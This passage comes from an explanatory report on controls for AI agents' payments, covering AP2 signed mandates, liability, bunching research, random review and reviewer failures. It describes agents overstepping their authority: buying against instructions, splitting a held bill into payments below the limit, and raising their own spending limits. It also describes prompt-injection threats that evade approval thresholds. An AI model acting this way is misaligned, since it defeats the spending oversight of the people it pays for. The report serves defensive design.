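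ChatGPT Wallet requires a person to approve each payment. Wagman doesn't want this, and calls an agent that needs such approval "a faster checkout button". Instead, the principal can approve the instruction by signing a mandate, and software can check each purchase against the mandate's conditions.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. Version 0.2 added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. Google's example is buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

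AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Both start out open, which means that they contain conditions but aren't yet tied to a purchase. The agent later creates a closed version of each for one particular basket. A sample purchase of limited-edition gold trainers in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* shows how this works:

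1. **Draft.** The user asks for the trainers. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair, from one named shop, at no more than $200.
2. **Sign.** A trusted surface, which is a screen that no language model runs, shows the user these conditions. The user approves them with a check such as a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them. In the sample, they expire after an hour.
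3. **Shop.** The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a checkout that lists the trainers at $199.
4. **Close.** The agent signs closed mandates with its own key. They contain a hash of the shop's checkout, so nobody can use them for a different basket.
5. **Get a token.** The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet. The provider checks them and issues a payment token.
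6. **Pay.** The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks that the basket meets the user's conditions. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment.
7. **Record.** The shop and its processor return signed receipts.

The checks must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in the process as a possible attacker. Someone who takes over the agent after the user has signed can make it buy the trainers at a bad moment, but not send $200 to a stranger.

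The user has less protection while the agent is drafting the mandates. An agent that has already read an attacker's text could add the attacker's shop to the list of sellers. The trusted surface would show the extra shop, but the user would have to notice it.

The designers also leave open two choices that affect how much a mandate protects the user. The first is whether to set an expiry date. Version 0.2 requires the agent's key but only recommends an expiry date, which should be as early as the task allows. Without one, a mandate could remain valid after it has been forgotten, like the permission that attackers used at Ronin. The second choice is whether the user signs the mandates with their own credential or the company that provides the agent signs them after obtaining the user's consent. Having the company sign is simpler, but if the agent makes a bad purchase, the evidence that the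 user consented comes from a company that may be at fault.

### What the conditions can express

These are the main conditions in version 0.2, with examples based on the documentation:

| Condition | What the software checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The basket contains the right items in the right quantities, with no extras | One pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks |
| Payee | The seller is on the user's list | Two named shops |
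| Amount range | The payment is between a minimum and a maximum | $10 to $100.50 |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones stays within a total | $1,000 |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the agent hasn't made too many | Monthly, up to 12 times |
| Execution date | The payment falls within a set period | 31 March to 30 April 2026 |

Suppose a company pays for a subscription under a mandate that combines the table's amount range, budget and recurrence conditions. An agent that paid the maximum every month could make nine payments, for a total of $904.50. The tenth would fail because it would bring the total to $1,005, which is over budget, although the recurrence condition alone would allow twelve. If the mandate also named the supplier, the agent couldn't switch to the cheaper seller that PYMNTS describes.

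In AP2, the companies that check the payment mandate have to keep the running total. If two wallet providers accept the same mandate, they need a shared record, or each could allow the full $1,000.

Confusing units can also produce the wrong limit. The documentation specifies amount ranges in whole cents, but one of its examples appears to use dollars. If a company writes a $1,000 limit as 100,000 cents and the checking software reads the number as dollars, its deterministic code will apply a $100,000 limit every time.

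### Using a mandate only once

A mandate for one pair of trainers could pay for ten pairs if the agent used it at ten checkouts before anyone recorded the first sale. AP2 therefore forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until the agent has a signed receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. If the first shop doesn't reply, the agent has to wait, even if the trainers sell out elsewhere. A user who wants repeated payments can allow them with a recurrence condition.

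This rule is weak because it mainly restrains the agent, which the designers treat as a possible attacker. They suggest that ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key, and require builders to stop the language model from tampering with receipts. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. A principal should choose a wallet that rejects them, since that would still offer protection if an attacker took over all of the agent's software.

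### AP2 is not yet a finished standard

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for signing in without passwords, but the donation doesn't make AP2 a FIDO standard. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, its payments working group is developing specifications for purchases by agents and will evaluate and build on AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related contribution from Mastercard. Members from Mastercard and Visa chaired the group when the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced the work on 28 April, so the two largest card networks will strongly influence the specifications.

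Mao and colleagues found that AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026. AP2 supported cards first, and support for instant bank transfers is still planned, so the invented company couldn't yet rely on it to pay suppliers by bank transfer. Because there is little evidence from use, the case for AP2 rests mostly on its design.

### What a signature can't prove

Wagman considers signed mandates necessary but not sufficient. A signature can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest.

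The conditions in version 0.2 leave out much of what the family wants from its holiday. The execution date controls when the agent pays, not when the family travels. The family could list the exact flights it would accept, but then it would have done much of the agent's work. No condition covers distance from the beach. The documentation has a similar example, in which a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but no condition covers how close the seats are to the stage.

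Developers can add new conditions by specifying a name, a data format and a method of checking. Software that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed. This is the safe choice, but a condition about seats then works only with ticket sellers whose software supports it, and an agent limited to those sellers might be unable to get concert tickets.

A different objection concerns evidence. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a dispute over a shirt. A user tells an agent to look for a shirt under $30 but not to order anything, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

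This can happen when a user gave the agent standing access to a shop weeks earlier. The shop receives a valid access token and completes the order, while the instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider. AP2 would prevent this purchase if the user had signed no mandate, because the agent couldn't get a payment token. But this protection fails if the agent can also log in to a shop where the user has saved a card. A principal who adopts mandates therefore also has to revoke the agent's older means of access to the money.

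Even for purchases that go through AP2, the evidence is split between the shop, which holds the checkout mandate, and the credential provider, which holds the payment mandate. A hash links the two, so an investigator with both can show that they belong to the same purchase. But version 0.2 doesn't specify how a bank should obtain these records in a dispute or how long anyone must keep them, so the shop might have deleted the checkout mandate that proves the customer right.

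The mandates also record the agent's version of the task, which may differ from the user's words. Luitel wants the provider to keep the original request too, and to have the user approve the limits derived from it. AP2 meets the second request, since the agent must repeat what it expects to buy before the user approves. But if the user approves an inaccurate version of the task, only the original request can show where the mistake began.

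Other parts of the card industry are working on the same problem. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes Verifiable Intent as an "evidence layer" that lets card issuers, networks and merchants check what a user approved without relying on one company's private logs. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, the technical body behind chip cards, was developing a way to give participants in a card payment similar information. EMVCo has released the framework only as a draft for comment, so banks can't yet count on having that evidence.

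### Conditions that make the agent ask

Supporters of mandates can partly answer the objection about judgement by adding a duty to ask, such as Wagman's "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". With this condition, the family would have seen the flight dates before paying and could have spotted the wrong weekend. The agent could still have booked the badly placed hotel without asking if the booking was refundable, but the family could then have cancelled it.

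Such a condition focuses review on payments where a mistake costs the most. In the earlier calculation, a review broke even at $500 if the principal could recover nothing, and at $5,000 if 90% of a loss was recoverable. By those figures, a $900 flight is worth checking if it is non-refundable but not if 90% of the fare is refundable. A threshold based only on the amount would treat both cases the same.

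Version 0.2 has no standard condition for refunds, but it does have ways to stop a payment unless the user approves it. If a shop's software can't tell whether a basket meets a condition, it can return an error that leads the agent to ask the user to approve the exact purchase. A shop can also insist on confirmation if the user's request doesn't name a specific product. If the software finds that a basket clearly breaks a condition, it rejects the mandate. The agent could then ask the user to approve the basket directly, but the protocol doesn't require it to.

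Refund terms are hard to check automatically. In the sample purchase, the shop describes its policy as "30-day returns". A person understands this, but deterministic code can't reliably interpret every seller's wording, such as an airline's offer of a voucher minus a fee. Sellers would need a standard field stating how much of the price the buyer can get back, and until when. Because the seller signs the checkout, a false entry would be strong evidence for the buyer.

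Requiring the agent to ask also brings back some of the interruptions that mandates were supposed to remove. Someone who books mostly cheap, non-refundable train tickets would have to approve nearly all of them. Adding an amount, such as "ask about anything non-refundable over $100", would reduce the interruptions but reintroduce a spending threshold. The two approaches work better together, with conditions to limit what the agent may buy and an amount to determine which of the remaining risks a person should review.

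### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

US consumer law gives the family in Wagman's example little help. The caps on losses from a stolen debit card don't apply to transfers the customer authorised. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it. The official commentary applies this even when that person exceeds the customer's instructions, so a customer who lends a co-worker a debit card to withdraw $50 bears the loss if the co-worker takes $500.

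Goodwin applies similar reasoning to agents. A customer could argue that software isn't a "person" under the rule, but relying on a court to agree would be unwise. Regulation E makes an exception once the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Someone who stops using an agent should therefore notify the bank as well as delete the app.

Paying by credit card might not help the family either. The airline and hotel supplied what the agent agreed to buy, so the family's complaint is about the agent.

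A signed mandate could help or hurt the customer. If the agent bought from a shop that wasn't on the mandate's list, the mandate would show that someone should have refused the payment. If the family had signed a mandate whose only condition was a $5,000 budget, it would show that the agent stayed within its authority. AP2's records are meant to help card networks decide who is liable, but the protocol doesn't settle that question.

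Businesses that pay by wire face a stricter rule under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the law under which Choice Escrow lost its case. An agent using its own valid credentials will normally pass the bank's security procedure, which checks who sent the order but not whether the company wanted the payment. The order will then generally bind the company even if the money goes to the wrong supplier.

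A company can shift some of this risk to the bank with a written agreement that restricts which orders the bank may accept. Under Article 4A, a bank that wants to hold the customer to an unauthorised order must show that it complied with any such agreement. If the bank has agreed to pay only listed suppliers and then pays someone else, the company has a much better claim. The same allowlist in the company's policy engine might stop the payment, but it wouldn't give the company a claim against the bank if the engine failed. Many firms already have their own checks, and PYMNTS reports that 57% of surveyed finance chiefs require two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments.

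Wagman says no rule decides who should bear the loss when an agent misjudges. This doesn't contradict Goodwin's view of the law between customer and bank, because Wagman is also asking about the agent's provider, the merchant and the platform that ranked the options. A customer who can't recover money from the bank may still have a claim against one of them.

Wagman suggests that whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply should pay for it. For the holiday, the family might pay if it never gave the dates, or the agent's provider might pay if the model misread them. The airline might have to pay for the missing bags, since its agent proposed the change. A single trip could therefore produce several disputes, and settling them would require the original instructions.

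The card industry solved a simpler version of this problem when it introduced chip cards. It made any party that hadn't adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave banks and shops a reason to upgrade, and it was fairly easy to tell who had. Card networks could similarly charge losses to a company that accepted an agent's payment without checking the mandate. But that wouldn't help the family if the purchase met every condition they had signed. Wagman also doubts that companies will settle liability through private standards, because each would prefer someone else to bear the loss.

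Signed conditions may not prevent conflicts of interest. If two hotels meet the family's conditions and one pays the agent's provider a commission, the agent could choose that one without breaking the mandate. OpenAI isn't taking a cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects business models to change and wants an enforceable duty of loyalty that includes disclosing paid influence.

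### Senate bill S. 5051

A bill before the US Senate would impose duties of this kind on some agents. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July 2026. In a summary of an earlier draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) argued that an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must act in a "fiduciary-like manner", meaning it must put the user's interests first.

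The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes four main parts. Large online platforms would have to let users delegate their access to agents and make their services work with registered agents. Agents would owe users duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity, and users couldn't waive those duties. The FTC would run a register in which providers certify that they comply.

None of these parts specifies who pays for a bad purchase. The duties might help a customer whose agent leaked a card number, but it is less clear that they would cover a customer whose agent booked the wrong weekend.

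The bill would do more about evidence. According to Luitel, it would generally require agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority and for keeping auditable records. But it wouldn't expressly require the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service to link their records. In the shirt dispute, the provider would have a better log of its agent's actions, but the user might still be unable to connect that log to the charge.

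The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) records that the Senate referred the bill, S. 5051, to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Warner introduced it. If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in a few weeks, on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to introduce it again.

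## Do limits hold when payments are split?

The invented company's agent needs the finance manager's signature to pay $12,000 but can pay $500 alone. Critics of spending limits say that any fixed threshold encourages payments just below it, so whoever controls the agent can avoid needing the signature by splitting one large payment into 24 small ones. Defenders reply that only limits on single payments have this problem, and that a company can fix it by adding payments together and checking some of the small ones at random. How well this works depends mostly on which payments the company adds together.

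### Splitting without meaning to

An employee who knows the rule, or an attacker who has taken over an agent, may deliberately split a payment so that nobody will look at it. But an agent can also split a payment without trying to hide anything. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the agent to pay a $1,500 plumbing bill today, and the policy engine holds the payment for 24 hours because it exceeds $500. To finish the task, the agent tries $500, which goes through, and then pays the remaining $1,000 in two more $500 payments. It may even list all three in its daily summary.

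People also split purchases. *Alleged Split Purchases at the VA St. Louis Health Care System* (2018), a review by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), examined 268 card purchases that the hospital system made from one building contractor in 2014 and 2015. The reviewers classed 178 of them, worth about $425,000, as split purchases. In one case, an employee who needed fire stops in six rooms of the same building made six purchases totaling almost $15,000. Staff believed that the same work in a different room counted as a different purchase, because the accounting department had told them so at a training session several years earlier. They had all completed their required card training, and the reviewers concluded that managers had not asked them to split purchases.

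Those employees needed a clearer rule, and an innocent agent may need only an instruction to wait when the engine holds a payment. Wording the refusal as "This bill needs approval as a whole" rather than "$1,500 is over the limit" could help, because it gives the agent less reason to try a smaller amount. An attacker would ignore either message, so the engine still has to enforce the rule, for example by keeping track of payments it has held. If the $1,500 bill is in the queue, the engine should also hold a $500 payment towards the same bill.

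### What auditors find on government cards

US federal employees use purchase cards for small items that don't need competitive bids. Congress raised the limit for these "micro-purchases" from $2,500 in 1994 to $10,000 by 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*.

Many of the splits that auditors describe are easy to spot. The Washington Examiner's *South Carolina Veterans Affairs employees misused government purchasing cards, IG finds* describes a Charleston audit in which 35 of 139 sampled purchases were splits. Employees with a $3,000 limit bought $5,483 worth of lock-and-key sets by paying the same seller $2,800 for keys and $2,683 for locks, seven minutes apart. At the National Archives, NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) found only one split in a sample of 49 high-risk transactions. A cardholder with a $5,000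 limit had paid for one truck shipment with two charges, a minute apart, that totaled $5,794.71.

These cases support the defenders of limits. A system that added up each card's purchases from each seller over a day would have flagged both splits before the second charge went through. The cases also show that a rule achieves little if nobody applies it. A 2019 audit had recommended that the National Archives tell its approving officials to look for split purchases, and by August 2025 it hadn't done so.

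Auditors flag far more cases when they search every transaction by computer. Potential splits made up 12.4% of the VA's card transactions in fiscal 2017, according to VA OIG's *FY 2017 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2018). For 2019, FEDweek, a news site for federal employees, reports about 226,000 potential splits worth more than $560 million. That is roughly 3% of the year's transactions and 11% of the spending. The higher limit may explain part of the fall from 12.4% of transactions, since fewer groups of purchases add up to more than $10,000, but the auditors may also have changed how they matched transactions.

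Most of these cases are unconfirmed. A computer search can flag two unrelated orders from the same shop as a split purchase, and it can miss a purchase that two colleagues divided between their cards. A split purchase also isn't necessarily theft. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards*, a review by Congress's audit office of small purchases across the government, found little evidence of potential fraud but found gaps in the paperwork.

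### How economists measure bunching

Auditors look for suspicious pairs of payments, while economists look at the sizes of all the payments together. If a threshold had no influence, the number of payments would fall gradually as the amount rose. Bunching is an excess of payments just below the threshold, often with a gap just above it.

To measure it, researchers sort payments into narrow bands by size and count the payments in each band. They fit a smooth curve to these counts, leaving out the bands just below the threshold. The curve then gives an estimate, called the counterfactual, of how many payments those bands would have contained without the threshold. If Cⱼ is the observed count in band j and Eⱼ is the curve's estimate, the excess is

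B = Σ (Cⱼ − Eⱼ),

added up over the bands that the researchers left out. Dividing B by the average of Eⱼ makes it possible to compare a large set of payments with a small one.

Suppose the company sorts its agent's payments into $25 bands. The curve predicts 20 payments from $450 to $475 and 18 from $475 to $500, but the company counts 22 and 70. The excess is 2 + 52 = 54 payments, or about 2.8 times the average predicted for one band.

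Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, applied this method to public procurement in the Czech Republic. Until July 2006, officials had to open contracts to any firm. A reform then let them invite five or more firms of their choice for contracts they expected to cost less than a threshold, which was 20 million crowns (about $1 million) for construction. An earlier version, in Palguta's doctoral thesis (2016), covers more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010. Just below the construction threshold, the excess was more than nine times the average predicted for one band. The corresponding figures were about three times for services and twice for goods. In total, the estimated excess was 11% of the contracts officials awarded under the new procedure.

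People like round numbers, so some contracts would probably cluster at 20 million crowns even without a threshold. The thesis therefore also compares the same bands before and after the reform, which is more convincing because officials liked round numbers before 2006 too. The number of contracts in the last band below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. A company could likewise compare its agent's payments before and after introducing a $500 limit, since many honest bills come to exactly $500.

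The Czech results also give some reason to suspect corruption. After the reform, construction contracts just below the threshold were roughly three times as likely to go to firms with untraceable owners. These firms' prices on such contracts were about nine percentage points higher, relative to the official estimate, than those of firms with known owners. But Palguta had no data on the quality of the work, so some of the extra money may have paid for better work.

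### When bunching isn't splitting

Czech officials could get a contract under the threshold without splitting it. They estimated its value themselves before any firm bid, so they could write down a lower figure.

Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, tried to distinguish shifting from splitting in about 120,000 Colombian contracts. In their example, a buyer who expects to spend $7,250 and faces a threshold of $7,112 can shift the contract, by lowering the estimate to $6,900, or split it into two contracts of $4,000. Only splitting increases the number of contracts. By comparing public bodies that had similar budgets but different thresholds, they found that buyers mainly shifted contracts at the lower of Colombia's two thresholds. Splitting seemed to be the main practice at the higher one. They argue that buyers split less at the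 lower threshold because each extra contract needs its own auction, which isn't worth the trouble when the parts are small.

An AI agent can make 24 transfers with little more effort than one, so the extra work is much less of a deterrent than it is for a person. Studies of human buyers may therefore understate how readily an agent would split a payment.

Carril (2021), in *Rules versus discretion in public procurement*, found that US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016 bunched strongly at the threshold for using a simpler purchasing procedure, but found little sign of splitting. When the government raised the threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of fiscal 2011, the bunching moved to the new threshold. It was almost the same among offices and suppliers that had made only one contract with each other that year, and so couldn't have split a purchase between them. If offices had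 been splitting purchases to stay under the threshold, raising it should have led those with the most bunching to sign fewer contracts, but they signed more. Carril estimates that the change led to about 4,100 extra contracts a year and more than $500 million in extra spending.

If the company finds an unusual number of payments just below its $500 limit, it knows only that the limit is influencing its agent. The agent might be splitting bills, or it might be persuading suppliers to charge $495 instead of $520, which saves money. The company can find out which by checking whether the number of payments to each supplier has risen.

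Raising the threshold also had benefits. Among contracts that newly qualified for the simpler procedure, average cost overruns fell by about $2,800, or 32%, and delays fell by almost six days. Carril thinks the higher threshold didn't simply attract better contracts, but can't rule that out entirely. In Italy, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found that officials who kept contracts below a threshold got mixed results on price and better ones on other measures.

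These findings weaken the argument that a company should set its limits very low because people will try to get around them. Carril even estimates the best threshold for the US government would be $345,000. But that estimate assumes officials who share the government's aims handle most purchases (more than 82%, according to Carril). A company doesn't know the equivalent figure for its agent, and a single successful attack could suddenly change it.

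### Why structuring is a crime even with honest money

Rules under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required US banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split a transaction to avoid such a report, a practice known as structuring. Someone who deposits $30,000 of honestly earned cash in four lots of $7,500 to avoid a report has broken this law, even though the report would probably have had no consequences.

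The source of the money doesn't matter because the law exists to protect the reports. Investigators use them to look for drug money and undeclared income, and they can't tell an honest deposit from a criminal one without a record of both. If people with honest money could legally split deposits to avoid the reports, criminals could claim their money was honest too. Prosecutors would then have to prove the underlying crime before they could act on the splitting, often without the report that would have helped them prove it.

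The depositor's intention matters. A café that banks $6,000 in takings every evening isn't structuring, because it deposits what it earned that day. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had paid a casino debt with bank cheques of less than $10,000 each, because prosecutors hadn't shown that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, so prosecutors now need to prove only that the person knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. In 2019, Congress limited the tax authority's power to seize structured money that came from a legal source, but structuring remained a crime.

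An agent that pays a supplier $12,000 in 24 bank transfers isn't structuring, since no cash changes hands, but the company has a similar reason to forbid it. The finance manager can find the bad large payments only if all large payments arrive for review, including the honest ones. The company's rule is also easier to enforce than the law against structuring, because the engine only refers a payment to a person. It can act on the total without knowing why the payment was split, whereas a court must establish intent before it punishes anyone.

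### How little is known about AI agents

There is almost no direct evidence of how often AI agents split payments. The audits and procurement studies are about people. Khan's catalogue of overspent budgets covers agents, but the most common cause was an agent repeating a failed request, not splitting a payment. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a check that takes earlier payments into account prevented splitting in simulated transfers. They designed the test to illustrate their method, not to measure how common splitting is.

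The case for adding payments together therefore rests mainly on arithmetic, since a correct running total limits spending whether or not the agent tries to split a payment. There isn't yet enough evidence to judge how much inconvenience a company should accept for that protection.

### A $12,000 payment in 24 parts

Suppose an attacker gets a supplier onto the company's allowlist and uses the agent to pay it $12,000 in 24 payments of $500. Each payment is within the single-payment limit. The $2,000 daily cap allows four a day, so it doesn't prevent the loss but spreads it over six days, which gives the company time to notice.

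The $12,000 takes six days only if the agent pays nothing else. If ordinary bills use up $1,500 of the cap each day, only one of the $500 payments fits, and the $12,000 takes 24 days. When the extra payments use up the rest of the cap, legitimate bills may start to exceed it, so the first sign of trouble could be a supplier asking about an unpaid bill.

Random review gives the company another chance to notice split payments. Suppose the engine picks 5% of small payments at random and holds each one until a person has checked it. The chance that none of the 24 payments is selected is 0.95²⁴, or 29%, so there is a 71% chance that a person checks at least one. If reviewers recognise 80% of the bad payments they check, the chance of catching any given payment is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.96²⁴, or 62%.

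That 62% makes the review sound more effective than it is, because a catch on the twentieth payment saves very little. Even if the first catch stops all later payments, an average of 15 of the 24 go out, so the company still loses about $7,500. The table shows how this changes with the share of payments reviewed. The costs assume 180 small payments a week and $4 per review, as in the earlier examples.

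| Share reviewed | Touches at least one | Catches at least one | Average loss | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 18% | $10,900 | $7 |
| 5% | 71% | 62% | $7,500 | $36 |
| 10% | 92% | 86% | $5,000 | $72 |
| 20% | 99.5% | 98% | $2,600 | $144 |

Raising the share from 5% to 10% costs another $36 a week and saves about $2,500 each time someone attempts a split like this one. The increase pays for itself if the company expects an attempt at least once every 70 weeks or so. It pays for itself sooner if the extra reviews also catch ordinary mistakes.

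Random review works best against payments split into many small parts. If the same $12,000 went out as 120 payments of $100, randomly reviewing 5% of payments would have a 99% chance of catching at least one. For a $1,500 bill split into three parts, the chance is only 12%.

The engine should choose which payments to review only after the agent has submitted them, so that the agent can't know in advance which ones will be checked. The reviewer also needs to see other recent payments to the same supplier, because a $500 cleaning bill may look normal until the reviewer notices that it is the ninth that week. Reviews have to happen promptly, because a company that checks its sample at the end of the month might discover the pattern after the whole $12,000 has gone.

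### Which payments to add together

The VA's guidance on split purchases is a useful starting point for deciding what to count. According to the VA OIG, it gives four examples: several purchases from one seller on the same day, similar items from several sellers on the same day, similar items over a longer period, and similar purchases by several cardholders who share an approving official. In each case, the purchases count as a split only if their total exceeds the limit and the buyer knew the full requirement when making the first one. An engine usually can't determine what the buyer knew, so it will sometimes stop purchases that only look like splits.

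**Payee.** The company could require the finance manager's signature once payments to one supplier exceed $5,000 in any 30 days. In the example, ten payments of $500 would reach that total, and the eleventh would go to the manager with a list of the first ten. If the manager recognised the problem, the company would lose $5,000 instead of $12,000. The $500 threshold needs a similar total, so the engine could hold payments to a supplier for 24 hours once they exceed $500 in a day. This would also have delayed most of the plumbing bill.

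This rule would cause the most trouble with regular suppliers. A caterer who charges $300 every working day would pass $5,000 on the 17th working day, and further bills would then need the manager's approval. The company could give the caterer a higher limit, but someone would have to set it and revise it when the office grew. A period longer than 30 days would catch payments split over more time, but it would also add together more unrelated bills.

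A limit on the total paid to each payee misses a $12,000 office refit that the agent splits among a painter, an electrician, a carpet shop and a furniture shop at $3,000 each. To catch this, the engine has to add up everything the company spends under the refit's project or purchase order. A person should create that project or purchase order, because the agent could otherwise label each payment with a different purpose.

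This makes small purchases slower, since even a $12 box of screws needs an order number. The labels also can't be too broad or too narrow. If the company files everything under "maintenance", fixing a blocked drain could use up the allowance for light bulbs. If it creates a label for each room, it repeats the mistake the hospital staff made in St. Louis.

**Owner.** One person may own several suppliers, so the engine should add together payments to suppliers that share an owner or a bank account. This works only if the company can find out who the owners are. It would have failed for the Czech firms with untraceable owners. A cautious company could set one shared limit for all suppliers whose owners are unknown.

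Honest suppliers would then have to wait while someone checked who owned them. A self-employed gardener who appears in no company register might share an allowance with a dozen strangers. The engine would also count two branches of a large chain as one supplier, even if they had no dealings with each other.

These totals need to cover every agent the company uses, and every card, bank account and cryptocurrency wallet those agents can draw on. If the company has three agents and each has its own $2,000 daily cap, together they can pay out $12,000 in two days. A card issuer sees only what happens on its card, so the company probably has to keep the combined total itself. The engine should also reserve money as it checks each request, because agents in Khan's tests easily overspent a shared budget when money wasn't reserved.

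One agent can use up most of a shared cap and leave too little for the others. If the travel agent books $1,900 of train tickets in the morning, the invoice agent can pay almost nothing until the next day. Setting aside part of the cap for each agent avoids this but leaves some of the cap unused. A shared cap also depends on a single counter, and if it breaks down, every agent has to stop.

All these totals give the finance manager more to review. If 15 legitimate payments a week need approval because of them, checking each for eight minutes takes two hours. A company could start with totals for each payee and for all its agents together, which need only information it already has. Totals by purpose and owner depend on labels and ownership records that someone must keep accurate, so they make most sense where the company spends enough to justify the work.

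### Losses that payment totals miss

A company can lose money without making an obvious payment. If a trading agent sells a $10,000 holding for $7,000, the company loses $3,000 even though it receives money. The engine that enforces the limits would have to compare each trade with a price from an independent source and add up the shortfalls, because many slightly bad trades can cost as much as one very bad one. This would delay some legitimate trades, especially in rarely traded assets that have no reliable price.

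Totals by payee don't catch long commitments either. A three-year lease at $450 a month costs $16,200, but the supplier never receives more than $5,000 in 30 days. The engine should therefore count the full $16,200 when the agent signs. For a subscription that the company can cancel at any time, the engine should count only what the company would owe if it cancelled immediately. Otherwise, even a streaming subscription would need the finance manager's signature.

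A higher limit also allows more spending later, and Breckenridge and colleagues found that agents sometimes raise their own limits. The company could treat each increase as a payment equal to the extra spending it would allow. Raising the daily cap from $2,000 to $3,000 lets an agent spend another $30,000 over 30 days, so it should need the same approval as a $30,000 payment. The engine should measure each increase from the last cap the finance manager approved. Otherwise, someone could split the increase into steps too small to need approval.

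## Do human reviewers catch bad payments?

Adding a supplier's payments together sends more of them to the finance manager, but this saves money only if the manager notices what is wrong. Every tiered scheme similarly relies on the person above its threshold to catch bad payments. At Citibank in 2020, three people approved a payment because they misunderstood what their software would do. At the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, the signers' screens showed false information, so careful reading wouldn't have helped. A reviewer may also miss a bad request after approving hundreds of harmless ones.

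### Citibank's $900 million mistake

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and had to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in the bank's software was to enter the loan as if Revlon were paying it off, then divert the principal (the sum Revlon had borrowed) to an internal account. The federal trial court in New York found that staff had to set three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", to divert it. They set only "principal", and the bank sent the lenders almost $900 million of its own money.

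One contractor entered the payment, another checked it, and a senior manager at Citibank gave the final approval. All three believed that setting the "principal" field was enough, although the bank's manual said otherwise. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount. The interest did have to leave the bank, so the warning matched what they expected.

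The payment would have been much harder to approve if the screen had shown that $900 million was about to leave. Staff discovered the mistake the next day, so a 24-hour hold might also have prevented the loss if somebody had made the same check before the money left.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and the trial court ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed that ruling on 8 September 2022. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the lenders should have suspected a mistake, partly because Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Citibank settled with the last ten lenders in December 2022, 28 months after the payment, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. Such errors are rare, but the Dickinson Law article counts five mistaken wires of hundreds of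 millions of dollars each that became public between 2014 and 2022.

### The transfer Bybit's signers couldn't see

On 21 February 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, logged on to approve what looked like a routine transfer between two of the exchange's accounts. Bybit kept the money in a Safe wallet, and two other executives also had to approve the transfer. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer phoned to say that all the ether was gone. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, puts the loss at $1.5 billion, the largest theft in the crypto industry's history.

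Hackers had tampered with the software that displayed the transaction. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the signers saw what appeared to be a legitimate transfer to the intended destination. But they were approving a different transaction, which gave the hackers control of the account.

The executives' signatures were genuine, but the executives had all relied on the same false information. They needed to check the transaction on equipment the hackers hadn't reached. A company that uses an AI agent has the same problem if its finance manager reviews payments on a page the agent can alter.

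### Displays that decode a transaction

Cryptocurrency signers can use a separate device that holds the key and has its own screen. Even if a hacker changes what the computer displays, the device can show the transaction it is about to sign. But these details often appear in an accurate but hard-to-read format meant for machines, according to *Clear Signing*, an Ethereum Foundation announcement (Bruikman, 2026). Approving a transaction without being able to understand it is called blind signing.

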